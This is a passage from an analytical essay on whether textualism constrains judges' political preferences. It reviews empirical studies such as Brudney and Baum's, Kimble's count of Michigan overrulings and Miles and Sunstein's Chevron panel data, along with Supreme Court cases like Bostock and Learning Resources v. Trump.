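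*County of Washington v. Gunther* (1981) contains both kinds of disagreement over legislative history. Four women who guarded female prisoners in an Oregon county jail earned less than the men who guarded male prisoners. The Equal Pay Act of 1963 did not help them, because it requires equal pay only for equal work and the men each supervised many more prisoners. But the women claimed that the county had deliberately paid them less than the value it set for their jobs in its own survey, because they were women, while paying the men in full. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans sex discrimination in pay more broadly, but an amendment by Senator Wallace Bennett lets an employer pay men and women differently if the Equal Pay Act has "authorized" the difference.

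Bennett had told the Senate that his amendment was meant to keep Title VII from nullifying the Equal Pay Act if the two laws conflicted. Brennan, writing for a 5–4 majority, thought this was consistent with a narrow reading, in which the amendment preserved the Act's four defenses, including seniority and merit, and otherwise left women free to sue. Rehnquist, in dissent, thought Congress had deliberately limited pay claims to equal work in 1963, and that letting the women sue would nullify that choice. He also relied on a memorandum Bennett put in the Congressional Record in 1965, in which Bennett wrote that unequal pay violated Title VII only if it also violated the Equal Pay Act. Brennan gave this little weight because Bennett had written it after the law passed.

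The memorandum was clearer than anything said in 1964, and it favored the employer. Whether a judge should count it depends on the rule for statements legislators make about a law after the vote, and there are good reasons to ignore such statements. But each Justice applied the rule that helped the side he usually favored, and the legislative history did not determine which rule to apply.

The Justices argued about text in much the same way in *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018). Employees had signed contracts requiring them to take disputes to arbitration one at a time, and then sued together for unpaid overtime. The National Labor Relations Act protects their right to form unions, bargain collectively and engage in "other concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection". Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the five conservatives, applied the canon that general words at the end of a list cover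 only things similar to those before them. He reasoned that the list was about organizing and bargaining, so it did not cover procedures in court. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the four liberals, thought that workers who sue together over their wages are plainly acting in concert for mutual aid, and that Congress had added the general words to reach beyond the items on the list. She also drew on the Act's history and purpose.

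The Justices split exactly along political lines, and a reader without legal training can see the case for both readings. The canon requires a judge to decide what the listed items have in common, and Gorsuch could have chosen "things workers do together to improve their conditions" as easily as "organizing and bargaining".

*Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) is a stronger case for textualists. Title VII forbids an employer to discriminate against a person "because of such individual's" sex, and the Court had to decide whether that ban protects gay and transgender workers. Gorsuch wrote for a 6–3 majority that included Roberts and the four liberals. He asked what the words meant to the public in 1964 and consulted dictionaries of the period. He concluded that an employer acts "because of" sex whenever the result would have been different if the worker's sex had been different. By that test,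 an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men but keeps a woman who is also attracted to men has fired him partly for being a man.

Justice Samuel Alito, in a dissent that Thomas joined, also asked what the words meant in 1964 and consulted dictionaries, which defined sex as being male or female. He argued that nobody at the time would have taken a ban on sex discrimination to cover sexual orientation, and that an employer could refuse to hire gay people without knowing any applicant's sex. Gorsuch replied with the example of an application form that has a single box for anyone who is black or Catholic. An employer that rejects everyone who ticks the box discriminates by race and religion, even if it never learns which applied.

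Gorsuch and Alito disagreed about which context counts. Gorsuch took the meaning of each term and applied it to the facts. Alito gave weight to how readers in 1964 would have expected the law to apply. *Textualism's Defining Moment* lists this among the choices that textualism leaves open, and concludes that the evidence the Justices claim to apply does not constrain the Court's results. The dissenters' votes fit that conclusion, but Gorsuch's and Roberts's votes fit it less easily, because both are conservatives who reached a result that most conservatives disliked.

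An earlier case gives some reason to think that the statute's wording influenced the outcome in *Bostock*. In *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009), Thomas wrote for a 5–4 majority that "because of" in the federal age discrimination law requires an employee to prove that age was a but-for cause, meaning that the employer would not have acted without it. That conservative decision helped employers, but 11 years later Gorsuch used the same reading of "because of" in *Bostock* to support a liberal decision that helped employees. Thomas dissented in *Bostock*, however, so his own reading did not lead him to that result.

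Brudney and Baum's examples show that when ordinary meaning fails to produce agreement, it fails in the same ways as legislative history. They can't establish Krishnakumar's summary of the comparison in Jotwell, that the Justices fight over ordinary meaning just as much as they fight over legislative history. Brudney and Baum selected only decisions in which a dissent relied on the same source as the majority, which excluded unanimous decisions based on the text. Comparing how often the Justices disagree over each source would require the share of all opinions relying on that source that drew such a dissent.

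### One field and one author per case

Results from labor and employment law may not hold in other areas of law. In criminal cases, for example, conservative textualists have sometimes ruled for defendants, and tax law has its own interpretive conventions.

Decisions also differ within the field. Employment discrimination law includes several unanimous decisions in which conservative Justices relied on the text to rule for employees. Thomas wrote that former employees could sue for retaliation (*Robinson v. Shell Oil*, 1997) and that plaintiffs did not need direct evidence of a mixed motive (*Desert Palace v. Costa*, 2003). Scalia wrote that Title VII covers sexual harassment between men (*Oncale v. Sundowner*, 1998), though he accepted that Congress had not been chiefly concerned with it. He later ruled for black applicants to the Chicago fire department because the text supported them,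 regardless of what Congress had intended (*Lewis v. Chicago*, 2010).

These decisions are consistent with constraint, but liberals joined all of them, so the employees may have had the better argument under any method. The dataset combines them with decisions on overtime, pensions and arbitration. If ordinary meaning restrains conservatives in discrimination cases and gives them more discretion in the others, an average for the whole field will hide both effects. After 1986, conservative authors still ruled for employers more often when they used ordinary meaning than when they did not, so cases like *Oncale* did not reverse the overall pattern.

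The study's outcome rates cover only the Justice who wrote each majority opinion, which leaves out most of the votes. *Bostock* counts as a liberal result by a conservative author who relied on ordinary meaning, and so as evidence of constraint, but the three conservatives who relied on ordinary meaning to reach the opposite result are left out. *Epic Systems* counts as a conservative result by a conservative author, and Ginsburg's textual argument for the workers is left out. Opinion writers also aren't chosen at random from the majority. The Chief Justice, or the most senior Justice in the majority if the Chief Justice dissents, decides who writes, and may choose someone whose politics will keep a doubtful colleague in the majority. Cross's data avoided this problem because they included each Justice's vote, though they covered only a fifth as many cases.

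The most serious difficulty is that judges choose which interpretive tools to cite. Selective citation could widen the gap in opinions that rely on ordinary meaning even if the text changed no votes or restrained a few. *Two Roads Diverged* (Baum and Brudney 2019) provides some evidence that the case does not dictate the choice of tools. It compares how the federal appeals courts and the Supreme Court interpreted statutes in the same cases, and finds that the two levels of court relied on noticeably different sources. Because the statute and the dispute were identical, the difference must have come from the judges, their institutions or the lawyers' arguments, though not necessarily from politics.

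Brudney and Baum's data are poor evidence that ordinary meaning frees Justices to follow their politics, because selective citation could produce the whole effect. The data are better evidence against a strong version of the constraint hypothesis. If relying on the text regularly forced Justices into results they disliked, many of those results should appear in opinions that rely on the text, but conservatives after 1986 reached them less often in those opinions than in others. A textualist could answer that the constraint operates in cases the Court never hears, where the text is so clear that nobody appeals.

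### The claim to be first, and responses to the study

Brudney and Baum describe their article as the first systematic study to probe the validity of the constraint hypothesis, but earlier researchers had done more than this suggests. Howard and Segal, writing 24 years earlier, called their work on briefs "an initial systematic test" of arguments from text and intent. Cross then compared the same Justices' votes when they did and did not rely on plain meaning. In 2015, a critic of textualism writing for the American Constitution Society summarized six empirical studies. Four found a strong ideological bent in Scalia's opinions, and another drew on more than 600 Supreme Court cases to argue that Justices regularly use textual canons instrumentally.

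The claim is fair if taken narrowly. Studies of Scalia's results can show that his opinions leaned conservative, but not whether they would have leaned further without textualism. Howard and Segal measured lawyers' arguments, and Cross studied nine Justices over eight years. Brudney and Baum were able to find the reversal because, unlike these studies, they followed the use of both textualist tools and legislative history by authors from both camps through the whole rise of textualism.

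In her Jotwell review, Krishnakumar describes the textualists' claims as largely untested before this study, although she had reviewed Cross's book, in which he tested them. She accepts the main findings and calls the article an "admirable and welcome first foray", but notes that it is just one article and that much more work is needed. She doesn't discuss selective citation, although the caution she attached to her own study of substantive canons applies here too.

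Scalia and Garner offered a partial answer in *Reading Law*. They conceded that the text "sometimes provides no clear answer", and that a willful judge can then do as he likes, but they preferred an objective test that sometimes fails to one that invites judges to decide what the law ought to be. In Brudney and Baum's results, though, the only method that seems to have restrained conservative Justices was reading committee reports, and it did so in a single period. That evidence comes from one Court's conservative Justices, and after 1986 legislative history restrained them no better than ordinary meaning did.

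Some textualists defend their method on grounds other than constraint. *Faces of Formalism*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, separates two ideas usually grouped together as textualism. One is that judges should adhere to the original source of law, which for a statute is the enacted text. The other is that judges should follow predictable rules that limit their choices. A judge could accept every figure in Brudney and Baum's study and still hold the first view, on the ground that only the text passed both houses of Congress and went to the president. But she could no longer tell the public that her method keeps her politics out of the result.

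## Courts with textualist majorities: Michigan and the Roberts Court

For most of the years that Brudney and Baum studied, textualists on the US Supreme Court served with colleagues who preferred other methods. If textualism restrains judges anywhere, it should restrain them on a court where most of them profess it. The Michigan Supreme Court had a textualist majority for almost all of the years from 2000 to 2015, and the US Supreme Court has one now. Michigan's majority overruled earlier decisions almost entirely in one political direction. The textualists on the Roberts Court often disagree with each other, and both critics and defenders of the method can use those disagreements as evidence.

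### Michigan's overrulings

Joseph Kimble, the emeritus law professor and critic who summarized six empirical studies of textualism in 2015, then counted the cases in which the Michigan Supreme Court overruled earlier decisions. *The Ideology of Textualism* (Kimble, 2017) reports 96 overrulings over 15 years. Republican nominees and appointees who professed textualism held the majority throughout, except for some months in 2010.

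Kimble coded a civil overruling as conservative if it made it harder to sue or get relief, and a criminal one as conservative if it favored the prosecution, for example by making it harder to appeal. Fifteen cases fit neither category.

| Type of case | Overrulings coded | Conservative | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil | 48 | 46 | 95.8% |
| Criminal | 33 | 32 | 97.0% |
| Total | 81 | 78 | 96.3% |

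The 96.3% is therefore a share of 81 cases. *The Reality and Record of Textualism* (Kimble 2019) later gave the figure without mentioning the 15 cases Kimble had left out. Leaving them out doesn't matter much, because even if all 15 had been liberal, 81% of the overrulings would still have been conservative.

Overrulings are an unusual part of a court's work, however. Judges overrule only decisions they disagree with, and a conservative majority that replaces a more liberal one will mostly disagree with liberal decisions. Suppose the earlier court had misread the law in favor of plaintiffs and defendants 78 times and against them three times. A scrupulous textualist majority that corrected every mistake would produce Kimble's count, but so would a majority of conservative purposivists or one that voted purely on politics. The explanation that textualists were only correcting mistakes requires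 the earlier court's mistakes to have run 26 to 1 in one direction, which is hard to believe of any court.

Kimble also has no comparison group. To learn whether textualism widened or narrowed the ideology gap, he would need to know how the Democratic justices voted in the same 81 cases, or what a Republican majority that did not profess textualism would have overruled. He argues that textualism is as "squishy" as any other theory of interpretation, but he counted results only for textualism. He also openly opposes textualism, which he calls "the brand name for politically driven judging", and he did the coding himself. His rules are simple enough for someone else to check, so his views are a reason to repeat the count rather than to dismiss it.

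His account of how the Michigan majority defined ambiguity may be more informative than the count. The majority treated language as ambiguous only if the words were "equally susceptible" of more than one meaning. Suppose a worker under the invented clothing law claims pay for putting on a face mask, and a judge thinks it 55% likely that "protective clothing" excludes masks. On most courts she could call the phrase ambiguous and consult the committee report. Under Michigan's rule the text is clear and the employer wins. If her politics had moved her from 50% to 55%, they would have decided the case, and the rule would have barred her from consulting the report, which might have changed her mind.

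*Late-Stage Textualism* (Doerfler 2021) describes a similar change in the federal courts. Modern textualists accepted that the meaning of words depends on context and can be unclear. When a statute was unclear, many of them thought judges should leave the law as it stood or defer to officials who answer to voters. In Doerfler's account, the Republican Party turned against this restraint around 2015, and the judges it appointed began to treat statutes as if each had only one plausible reading. If judges can no longer stand aside in unclear cases, they have more decisions to make in which their politics can matter.

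### Three textualist readings of "because of sex"

*Bostock* shows how far judges who share a method can differ over a few words. Clayton County, Georgia, fired Gerald Bostock soon after he joined a gay softball league, and he sued under Title VII. Three conservative Justices wrote opinions, each claiming to apply the law's original public meaning. Gorsuch's majority opinion ruled for Bostock, while Alito and Kavanaugh dissented separately.

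Gorsuch defined "sex" and "because of" separately and then combined the definitions, an approach linguists call compositional.

Linguists also have terms for Gorsuch's disagreement with Alito over what readers in 1964 would have expected. A word's intension is the concept it expresses, and its extension is the set of things it covers. "Protective clothing" expresses the concept of clothing that shields the wearer from harm. A reader in 1964 might have listed aprons, gloves and boots, but not a kind of face shield invented in 1990, though it fits the concept. Gorsuch applied the concept expressed in Title VII, whereas Alito asked which cases a reader in 1964 would have listed.

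Kavanaugh thought judges should look for the ordinary meaning of a phrase, which can differ from the literal meaning of its words. An "American flag" could literally be any flag made in America, but people use the phrase for the Stars and Stripes. He argued that people likewise ordinarily distinguish discrimination because of sex from discrimination because of sexual orientation. He cited half a century of laws and decisions that treated the two separately, so his argument depended less than Alito's on public attitudes in 1964.

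| Opinion | Joined by | How the Justice read the words | What the Justice took as the guide to meaning | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch | Roberts and the four liberals | One by one | The concept in the enacted text | Employee |
| Alito | Thomas | As a whole | How people in 1964 would have applied it | Employer |
| Kavanaugh | No one | As a phrase | How people ordinarily use the phrase | Employer |

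The Justices also had to choose a provision and a year. Congress amended Title VII in 1991 to forbid employers to make sex even "a motivating factor" in a decision. Bostock would have won under either wording on Gorsuch's reasoning. Alito discussed both, but Kavanaugh ignored the later one. Alito also chose 1964 as the year that mattered. *Textualism's Defining Moment* questions that choice because Title VII did not cover county governments until 1972, and by then many gay people were publicly demanding equal treatment. Choosing 1964 also made Alito's case easier, because public hostility to gay people was at its most open before the protests of the late 1960s.

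Each of the three readings is respectable, and a judge who always used one of them would be constrained by it. The votes give some reason to doubt that the Justices are this consistent. Thomas usually reads statutes word by word when he writes the opinion, but he joined Alito's dissent. Gorsuch abandoned the word-by-word approach two years later in *NFIB v. OSHA*, when the Court blocked the Biden administration's Covid vaccination rule for large employers. The statute allowed emergency standards against "grave danger" from agents "determined to be toxic or physically harmful". Gorsuch and Thomas joined an unsigned opinion that relied on the idea that a workplace safety agency should not set broad public health policy.

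Gorsuch's opinion in *Bostock* also depended on earlier cases. The Cato Institute's *Justice Gorsuch's Legal Philosophy Has a Precedent Problem* criticizes him for quietly accepting, in *Bostock*, precedent that paid little attention to text, and quietly rejecting such precedent in *McGirt v. Oklahoma*, decided the same year. In *McGirt* he held that a large part of eastern Oklahoma was still a Creek reservation because Congress had never passed a law ending it. So even a strict textualist has to decide which precedents to build on, and the statute's text doesn't settle that.

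### Twelve choices that textualism leaves open

*Bostock* turned mainly on the first three of the twelve choices in *Textualism’s Defining Moment*:

1. Which provision to read
2. Which date's meaning to use, and whether to follow the concept or its expected applications
3. Whether to read word by word or as a whole
4. Whether to prefer ordinary or technical meaning
5. Which linguistic evidence to use, such as definitions and dictionaries
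6. Whether to read the words broadly or narrowly
7. How much of the surrounding law to treat as context
8. Which materials from outside the text to consider
9. Which precedents to follow
10. Which substantive canons to apply
11. How to reconcile statutes that conflict
12. When to abandon the text, for example because the result would be absurd

*King v. Burwell* (2015) is an example of the first. The Affordable Care Act offered tax credits to people who bought insurance through an exchange "established by the State", and many states had let the federal government set up their exchanges. Scalia argued that people in those states got no credit. Roberts found the Act ambiguous and allowed the credits. But another provision required federal exchanges to report the credits they had paid in advance, which makes sense only if their customers could receive credits. A textualist who started from that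 provision would have reached Roberts's result much more easily.

*HollyFrontier* (2021) concerned small oil refineries that could ask for an "extension" of a temporary exemption from renewable fuel rules. Some asked after their exemptions had lapsed. Barrett, in dissent, used dictionaries to argue that a lapsed exemption cannot be extended. Gorsuch, writing for the majority, cited other federal laws that used the word for a benefit revived after a gap. He said he was applying ordinary meaning, though his best evidence was this technical usage.

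Scalia himself took both sides on whether a statutory definition overrides a word's ordinary meaning. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), about a woman who had smeared an arsenic compound on her neighbor's mailbox, he said the statute's broad definition of a chemical weapon controlled, regardless of the term's ordinary meaning. In *Babbitt v. Sweet Home* (1995), an endangered species case, the law defined "take" to include "harm", but he relied on the traditional, narrower meaning of "take" and would have struck down a rule that limited what landowners could do to wildlife habitat.

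If each of the twelve choices had two options and all were independent, there would be 2¹², or 4,096, versions of textualism. *Textualism's Defining Moment* presents this as a rough calculation and acknowledges that it overestimates the practical possibilities, since a judge's choices may be linked. But a judge who settled all twelve questions in advance, in any combination, and never departed from her answers would be tightly constrained. The hypothesis is weakened only if judges change their answers from case to case, especially toward results they like.

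There is evidence that justices change their methodological choices from case to case. Alito and Thomas relied on historical context in *Bostock* but ignored it in *Arizona v. Navajo Nation* (2023), when they joined an opinion that the United States had no duty under an 1868 treaty to secure water for the tribe. Gorsuch gave history little weight in *Bostock* and *McGirt* but relied on it in his *Navajo Nation* dissent. His choices in the three cases favored gay workers and tribes, which suggests either a principle that the twelve choices don't capture or sympathies that a single liberal–conservative scale can't measure.

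In 637 cases from the Roberts Court's first fifteen and a half terms, a clear majority of the Justices, including all those widely considered textualists, also regularly used interpretive tools that textualist theory rejects. They often looked to present-day sources for the meaning of older laws. Krishnakumar (2026), in *Practical Consequences in Statutory Interpretation*, adds that textualists have long both criticized and made arguments based on a ruling's consequences. Tobia (2023), in *We're Not All Textualists Now*, says the Justices share only a thin commitment, which is to start with the text.

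### Nineteen cases that divided the textualists

*Textualism's Defining Moment* also reports who won in 19 cases from 2019 to 2023 that divided the textualists. All three or four liberal Justices were in the majority in 13 of them. Roberts and Kavanaugh were each in the majority 15 times, and Barrett was in the majority in 11 of her 15 cases. Thomas, Alito and Gorsuch were each in the majority only seven times. Roberts and Kavanaugh voted with Sotomayor and Kagan more often than with Thomas and Gorsuch.

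If the six conservatives used textualism only as cover for a shared program, one would expect different numbers. But the cases were picked because the textualists disagreed in them, and liberals could hardly win without that disagreement. The Court decided about 40 statutory cases a term, so these 19 are roughly a tenth of its statutory cases over five terms. The list is incomplete, and it can't show how often the textualists voted together for a conservative result.

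*Textualism's Defining Moment* nevertheless concludes that the Court's confused textualism "facilitates politically oriented judging", and traces the splits to different kinds of conservatism. It describes Thomas and Gorsuch as the strongest believers in free markets, Roberts and Kavanaugh as concerned with precedent and institutions and deferential to the White House on foreign affairs, and Alito as valuing tradition. It also says each Justice has "soft spots" where they behave differently than expected. This may be a fair description, but with enough exceptions it could explain any vote. Segal and Spaeth made the same complaint about the theory that Justices follow the law.

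### Tariffs and ghost guns

*Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) allows a rough test of that description. President Trump had imposed tariffs on goods from many countries under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the President "regulate … importation" in a declared emergency, and a group of importers sued. According to the Fed Circuit Blog (2026), the Court ruled against him on February 20 by six votes to three. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett joined the three liberals, while Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented, so the conservatives divided evenly.

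Roberts wrote that the President was claiming an unlimited tariff power from two words separated by 16 others, and that the words "cannot bear such weight" (SCOTUSblog, *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs*, 2026). The Act did not mention tariffs or duties, and no earlier president had read it this way. In dissent, Kavanaugh thought that text, history and precedent made the answer "clearly yes", because tariffs are a traditional way to regulate imports, like quotas and embargoes (quoted in Education Week, 2026). The dissenters also pointed out that nobody disputed the President's power under the Act to impose quotas or even stop all imports from a country, so it would be strange if he could not tax those imports (quoted in The Daily Signal).

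Both sides had a reasonable textual argument. A tariff regulates imports in an ordinary sense of "regulate," but a legislature that grants a power to tax usually mentions taxes. In Gorsuch's opinion in *Bostock*, it did not matter that nobody had expected the law to apply as it did. His vote in *Learning Resources* is somewhat hard to reconcile with that, because he joined an opinion that counted decades without such a tariff against the President. He could answer that presidents' past use of a power is better evidence of its limits than the public's expectations are.

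Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, a substantive canon under which Congress must speak clearly to give the executive branch a power of vast economic and political significance. Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part. Dorsey & Whitney's *Feb 20 Supreme Court Update* reports that Kagan, joined by Sotomayor and Jackson, wrote separately about the doctrine, and that Jackson wrote about the Act's legislative history. The six Justices thus agreed on the result but disagreed about what evidence should count.

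The major questions doctrine gives the best evidence of constraint in the tariff case. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch and Barrett invoked it against the Biden administration's vaccination rule for hospital staff. Gorsuch and Barrett have now applied it against presidents of both parties, including the one who appointed them. Thomas and Alito found clear authority for a Republican president's tariffs in the phrase "regulate … importation", after finding too little authority in the hospital law for a Democratic president's rule. Two cases are a small sample, though, and there may be good reasons to treat foreign trade differently from hospital staffing.

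The votes fit the sketch of the Justices' ideologies only half the time. Gorsuch voted against the tariffs, as a believer in free markets would, and Kavanaugh deferred to the President on a matter of foreign affairs. But Thomas voted to uphold the tariffs and Roberts voted to strike them down, the opposite of what the sketch suggests. Party loyalty doesn't explain the conservatives' votes either, though it explains the liberals' votes well enough, since all three voted against a Republican president.

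The year before, *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) had divided the textualists over a federal rule on kits for assembling untraceable "ghost guns" at home. Gorsuch wrote the majority opinion upholding the rule, and Thomas and Alito dissented. Popkin (2025) notes that the Court refused to apply the rule of lenity because "text, context, and structure" decided the case, while Thomas would have applied it. But in *Wooden v. United States* (2022), Gorsuch had wanted lenity to decide whether several burglaries in one night counted as one "occasion". Gorsuch's positions are consistent because lenity applies only when a law is ambiguous, but each Justice decides whether a law is ambiguous, and textualism has no agreed test for that. Michigan's "equally susceptible" rule is one test, but few if any other courts have adopted it.

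### What defenders can claim

These splits show that something besides party loyalty affects the votes. Justices who voted only on politics would not divide evenly over a Republican president's main economic policy, and Gorsuch would not have written *Bostock*. Defenders of textualism can attribute the splits to the method, but that would require evidence of a Justice sticking to one way of reading when it leads to results they dislike. The closest example is Gorsuch and Barrett's use of the major questions doctrine, but that doctrine isn't part of a statute's text.

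A more modest defense of textualism is that it narrows the options. First Things' *Why Textualism is Winning*, which is mainly about the Constitution, concedes that the text may leave three, four or more reasonable readings, but argues that this is far more determinate than the uncountable readings possible when judges aren't bound by the text. That is true, but ruling out implausible readings doesn't constrain which side wins if the two that remain favor opposite sides, as they did in *Bostock* and *Learning Resources*.

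Macleod (2025), in *Standard Textualism*, accepts that textualism may constrain who wins no better than its rivals do. He argues that it limits the Justices' freedom to replace the flexible standards in statutes with rules of their own, which he considers more important. In *Wooden*, for example, the Court could have announced that crimes at different moments always happen on different occasions, which would have lengthened many prison sentences. Instead, it kept to the ordinary meaning of "occasion", which depends on several factors. This limits the Justices but leaves more discretion to the trial judges who apply the factors, and those judges also have political preferences.

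Some evidence from employment discrimination law also supports the defenders. The federal agency that enforces these laws lists 59 significant Supreme Court decisions from 1995 to mid-2025. By one count, 17 of them rely extensively on textualist reasoning. Employees won ten of those, employers won five, and two had mixed results. Brudney and Baum found the opposite tendency in opinions by conservative justices, but their cases also include disputes about unions, overtime and pensions.

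The count is weak evidence, however. If each side had an even chance, a split at least as uneven as ten to five would occur about 30% of the time. No fixed rule determined which opinions were textualist enough to include, and an enforcement agency may be more inclined to list decisions that strengthened its laws. There is also no figure for the other 42 decisions, and if employees won two-thirds of those too, textualism would seem to have made no difference.

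Eyer's *Textualism as an Equality Practice?* (2026) makes the most developed case that textualism protects disfavored groups. It starts from a "thin" form of equality, in which everyone gets the benefit of the law as written. A textualist must apply a law at the level of generality at which Congress wrote it, so a general term covers everyone it describes unless the text makes an exception. A textualist must also follow the text whoever gains from it, which protects the victories that minorities win in Congress. Eyer argues that this thin equality helps secure "thicker", more substantive kinds, because judges have often decided that Congress could not have meant to include an unpopular group or burden a powerful one.

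Suppose the meat plant hires prisoners on day release, and the owner says Congress never considered prisoners when it wrote the protective clothing law. A judge who relies on what Congress probably intended might agree with him. A textualist has to ask whether a prisoner who works at the plant is an "employee". If he is, "each employee" includes him. The Court reasoned similarly in *Pennsylvania Department of Corrections v. Yeskey* (1998), holding that the federal disability law covers state prisoners. Eyer also cites *Bostock* and *McGirt*.

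She qualifies the claim heavily, noting that some laws are unequal as written and others are ambiguous. Strict attention to text can also remove protections that judges created, such as the canon of reading treaties in favor of Indian tribes, which would have helped the tribe in a case like *Navajo Nation*. She thinks only "formalistic" textualism, which confines judges to the text and close linguistic evidence, is likely to constrain them enough to protect anyone.

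The last qualification matters most for the constraint hypothesis, because the benefit Eyer describes depends on judges choosing the formalistic version of textualism and keeping to it even when it helps people they dislike. In *Bostock*, Alito and Kavanaugh also called themselves textualists, and their readings would have left gay workers without protection. The legal scholar Tara Grove classes Gorsuch as a formalist, but *Textualism's Defining Moment* finds him highly flexible in cases about Indian law, and he abandoned word-by-word reading in the vaccination case. Eyer herself takes seriously the objection that no theory of interpretation may be able to restrain judges' preferences.

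## Federal appeals courts: Chevron as a test of a binding method

Eyer's argument depends on judges voluntarily keeping to a strict form of textualism. Chevron deference, which the Supreme Court established in 1984 and ended in 2024, instead required federal courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that the agency administered. In the largest study of the federal appeals courts, liberal and conservative panels differed much less when they applied Chevron than when they did not. But some difference remained, and the panels had some choice about when to apply the rule.

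### Why appeals courts are a better place to look

The federal courts of appeals usually hear cases in panels of three judges. They must decide the appeals brought to them, while the Supreme Court picks mostly hard cases, so the text should answer a larger share of their cases. Each court assigns judges to panels roughly at random, so over many cases its liberal and conservative panels should receive similar disputes, and a difference in their results is evidence about the judges. The risk of reversal by the Supreme Court also gives appeals judges a reason to follow a prescribed method, and the Justices face no such risk.

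These advantages have limits. Barnett, Boyd and Walker (2018), in *Administrative Law's Political Dynamics*, caution that courts do not assign cases fully at random, and that different circuits (the regions the appeals courts serve) receive different kinds of case. Random assignment also does not determine which method a panel uses. The panel still decides how to read the statute, and it had some freedom to decide whether Chevron applied.

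### Which methods bind judges

If the Supreme Court used a dictionary to hold that "putting on" protective clothing does not include taking it off, every lower court would have to follow that reading of the statute, but no court would have to use a dictionary in the next case. Nash (2024) points out in *When Is Legal Methodology Binding?* that even when all nine Justices join a textualist opinion, they feel no obligation to be textualists afterwards.

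At her 2020 confirmation hearing, Amy Coney Barrett treated Chevron as a legal question, unlike the use of legislative history. She spoke freely about legislative history, calling it "a matter of interpretive philosophy", but declined to answer when a senator asked for her opinion of Chevron, as nominees do with legal questions that may come before the Court. Scalia also treated Chevron as law. When the Court narrowed it in *United States v. Mead* (2001), he protested that the decision made "an avulsive change" in judicial review.

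Nash attributes the difference to judges' incentives. Judges are more willing to accept a method as binding if it works like a rule and adds to the courts' legitimacy or power. They are less willing if it covers many cases or if its opponents have constitutional arguments against it. Judges who care mainly about results also gain little from binding themselves. On this account, textualism is a poor candidate because it would govern every statute and its supporters disagree about what it requires, whereas Chevron covered one class of cases and had two steps.

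Some scholars doubt that Chevron bound the Justices. According to Nash, Connor Raso and William Eskridge found that the Supreme Court often did not rely on Chevron, or even cite it, in cases about an agency's reading of a statute. By 2023 the Court had not used the two steps for six years, though *The Justice Department's Two Faces on the Chevron Two-Step* describes them as still "a first resort in the courts below". Lower courts may treat more methods as binding than the Justices do, and Nash credits Aaron-Andrew Bruhl with substantial evidence of this. The appeals courts, which had a higher court above them, are therefore the place to study what an enforced procedure does.

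### What the two steps required

Chevron was a rule about when to defer to agencies, not a theory of what statutes mean. Suppose the Labor Department issues a regulation stating that face masks are "protective clothing" under the invented statute, and the meat plant challenges it. At step one, the panel asks whether Congress clearly settled the question. If it did, the statute controls, whatever the Department thinks. If the words are ambiguous, the panel asks at step two whether the Department's reading is reasonable. A mask shields its wearer, so the panel should uphold the regulation, even if all three judges would have read the statute to exclude masks.

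At step one, judges still needed a method for deciding whether the statute was clear. The Supreme Court never settled which tools they should use or in what order, so two panels could both apply Chevron faithfully and disagree.

The Court intended Chevron to restrain judges' politics. It wrote in 1984 that courts must sometimes reconcile competing political interests, "but not on the basis of the judges' personal policy preferences". It left those choices to agencies because they answer to an elected president. The legal scholar Philip Hamburger objects that this only built a bias toward the government into judging. His objection shows why Chevron is an imperfect model for textualism. A judge who followed Chevron could restrain her politics by accepting the agency's answer, whereas a textualist has to find the answer herself.

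### Democratic and Republican appointees under Chevron

Early studies found substantial political differences in how appeals judges applied Chevron. According to Barnett and colleagues, a 1998 article by Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller examined about 170 cases from the appeals court in Washington, D.C., and found that panels were 31% more likely to defer when the agency's policy matched their own politics. Orin Kerr studied all published appeals decisions that applied Chevron in 1995 and 1996 and found that Democratic appointees upheld economic regulation 92% of the time and Republican appointees 68%.

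Miles and Sunstein (2006), in *Do Judges Make Regulatory Policy?*, collected 253 published appeals opinions from 1990 to 2004 that reviewed readings of law by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), two agencies whose decisions often divide the parties. Dropping 26 cases in which the court had not applied Chevron left 680 votes. They coded an agency decision as liberal if a company or industry group challenged it, and otherwise as not liberal. The table labels the second group conservative for simplicity.

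Democratic and Republican appointees each upheld the agencies about 64% of the time. A difference appeared when Miles and Sunstein separated liberal agency decisions from conservative ones and grouped the judges by who else sat on their panels.

| Judge's appointing party | Panel | Upheld liberal agency decisions | Upheld conservative agency decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | All panels | 73.9% | 51.1% |
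| Republican | All panels | 59.5% | 69.8% |
| Democratic | Three Democratic appointees | 85.7% | 54.2% |
| Democratic | Mixed | 70.1% | 50.5% |
| Republican | Mixed | 64.7% | 59.1% |
| Republican | Three Republican appointees | 50.6% | 100.0% |

The ideology gap across all panels was 14 points on liberal agency decisions and 19 points on conservative ones. It was 35 and 46 points between judges on one-party panels, but only 5 and 9 points between judges on mixed panels. This difference is a panel effect, meaning that the politics of a judge's colleagues on a panel influence the judge's vote. However, the most extreme figures come from small samples. For example, the 100% figure comes from 39 votes on 13 panels.

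Miles and Sunstein concluded that judges' political convictions strongly affected how they applied Chevron. But their appeals court figures cover only cases in which judges applied Chevron, so they can't show whether it reduced that effect. A 14-point political gap could mean that Chevron had no effect or that it reduced the gap from 40 points.

For the Supreme Court, Miles and Sunstein compared 69 decisions that applied Chevron with 15 that did not. Stevens, Souter, Ginsburg and Breyer upheld liberal agency decisions more often than Rehnquist, Scalia and Thomas did, by 39 percentage points with Chevron and 56 without. The three conservatives upheld conservative agency decisions more often, by 18 points with Chevron and 4 without. The gap was therefore narrower under Chevron for liberal decisions and wider for conservative ones, but 15 decisions are too few to support a firmer conclusion.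 Miles and Sunstein found no evidence that Chevron affected ideological voting on the Court.

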